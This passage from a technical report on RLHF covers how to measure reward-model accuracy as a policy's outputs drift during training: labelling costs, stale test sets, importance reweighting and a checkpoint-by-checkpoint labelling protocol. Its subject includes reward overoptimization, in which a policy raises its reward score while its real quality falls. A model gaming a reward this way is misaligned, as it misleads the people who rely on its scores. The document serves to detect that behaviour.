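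New pairs from the policy are easy to generate, but labeling them is expensive. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) observes that repeatedly collecting new preferences during training is often impractical with human annotators. In math, an answer key removes most of that expense, but many samples don't form a usable pair because the answers to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, this happened in 57 percent of the groups of eight answers written during training. At that rate, finding 1,000 prompts with both correct and incorrect answers would require sampling about 18,600 responses to 2,300 prompts.

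Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 inferences per reward model to measure overoptimization directly, and the best-of-N experiment by Wen and colleagues took about 35 million scores for ten reward models. At the speed Malik and colleagues report for an 8-billion-parameter model on RewardBench 2, Kim and colleagues' 500,000 inferences would take roughly ten hours. The policy has to generate the solutions only once, however many reward models score them. Ten hours of scoring is much less than the 768 GPU-hours of one PPO run, so direct measurement is a reasonable choice for a few finalist reward models when a program can check the answers.

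### How training makes test responses stale

A test set of the starting policy's responses becomes less relevant as training succeeds. Under the percentile formula from *Chasing the Tail*, a policy at the training optimum with a KL divergence of 2.0 draws 86 percent of its responses from the starting policy's top tenth by reward-model score. About 75 percent of the new policy's pairs have both responses in that tenth, compared with 1 percent of the starting policy's pairs.

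Reweighting can make old labels last longer. Each old pair gets a weight based on how much more likely the current policy $\pi_t$ is to write both responses than the starting policy $\pi_0$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_t(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of new pairs that would give an equally precise result. It falls quickly because a few pairs end up with most of the weight. In the percentile model, 1,000 labelled pairs from the starting policy have these values:

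| KL divergence from the starting policy | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.65 | 160 |
| 1.3 | 40 |
| 2.0 | 10 |

Real policies also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which would lower these numbers further.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same weights to retrain the reward model during PPO without new labels. It flattens the weights heavily because their raw values vary so much. On a summarization task with Pythia 1B, the policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 percent with ordinary PPO to 73.6 percent with two rounds of retraining. Each round took 52 minutes, and each stage of PPO took 169 minutes.

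Part of this improvement comes from changing the KL penalty rather than from fixing a stale reward model. The new penalty measures drift from the latest stage's policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, the new penalty alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without retraining the reward model.

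#### Accuracy at successive checkpoints

The clearest evidence of staleness would come from measuring a reward model's ranking accuracy on new pairs from successive checkpoints of one training run. A literature search found no such measurements for language models, though some may exist. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* describes accuracy falling quickly in a toy task, where the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Such a small network can fit only part of the reward surface, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence of how quickly a large reward model's accuracy would fall. Raychev and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy only on human-written stories.

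*Calibrated Decision Rewards* provides the closest evidence. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 GRPO steps. But an average can stay steady while the ranking of individual answers gets worse, and the paper reports ranking quality only for the run as a whole. Over that run, a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6 percent of the time. The policy also changed only moderately, improving from 72.2 to 76.8 percent on a separate math test, so a longer run could give different results.

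A test set can go out of date when a developer switches to harder prompts, even if the policy has hardly changed. In another run, on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the same reward model gave answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were. Its ranking figure was 89 percent.

### A protocol for one training run

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that overoptimization is hard to detect during training without labels on the kinds of responses the policy is exploring. A developer should therefore save part of the labelling budget for the training run. Suppose the budget is 1,200 labels, and two reward models from the policy's model family have done well on a public evaluation set.

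1. Take 2,000 prompts from the same source as the training prompts, but keep them out of training. Have the policy write two responses to each, and score them with both reward models. This step needs no labels.
2. Suppose the models rank 400 of the pairs in opposite orders. Label a random 200 of these without showing the labellers any scores. If the first model is right on 120, its estimated lead in accuracy is 4 points, with a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 to 6.7.
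3. Label a random 100 of the 1,600 pairs on which the models agree, to find out how often both are wrong. If they are right on 70, the first model's overall accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.60$, or 68 percent, and the second's is 64 percent.
4. Train with the first model and pause at three checkpoints. At each one, label 200 new pairs written by the current policy. An accuracy about 10 points below the original 68 percent would be too low to put down to chance.
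5. At each checkpoint, also label 100 pairs that set a response from the current policy against one from the previous checkpoint. If the current policy wins fewer than 40, it has probably got worse, and the developer should return to the earlier checkpoint even if the reward is still rising.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends, between checkpoints, tracking the distribution of scores and inspecting responses that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on an independent check. If accuracy falls at step 4 but the policy still wins its comparisons at step 5, its responses may have become more alike and therefore harder to rank, so the fall alone is not enough reason to stop.
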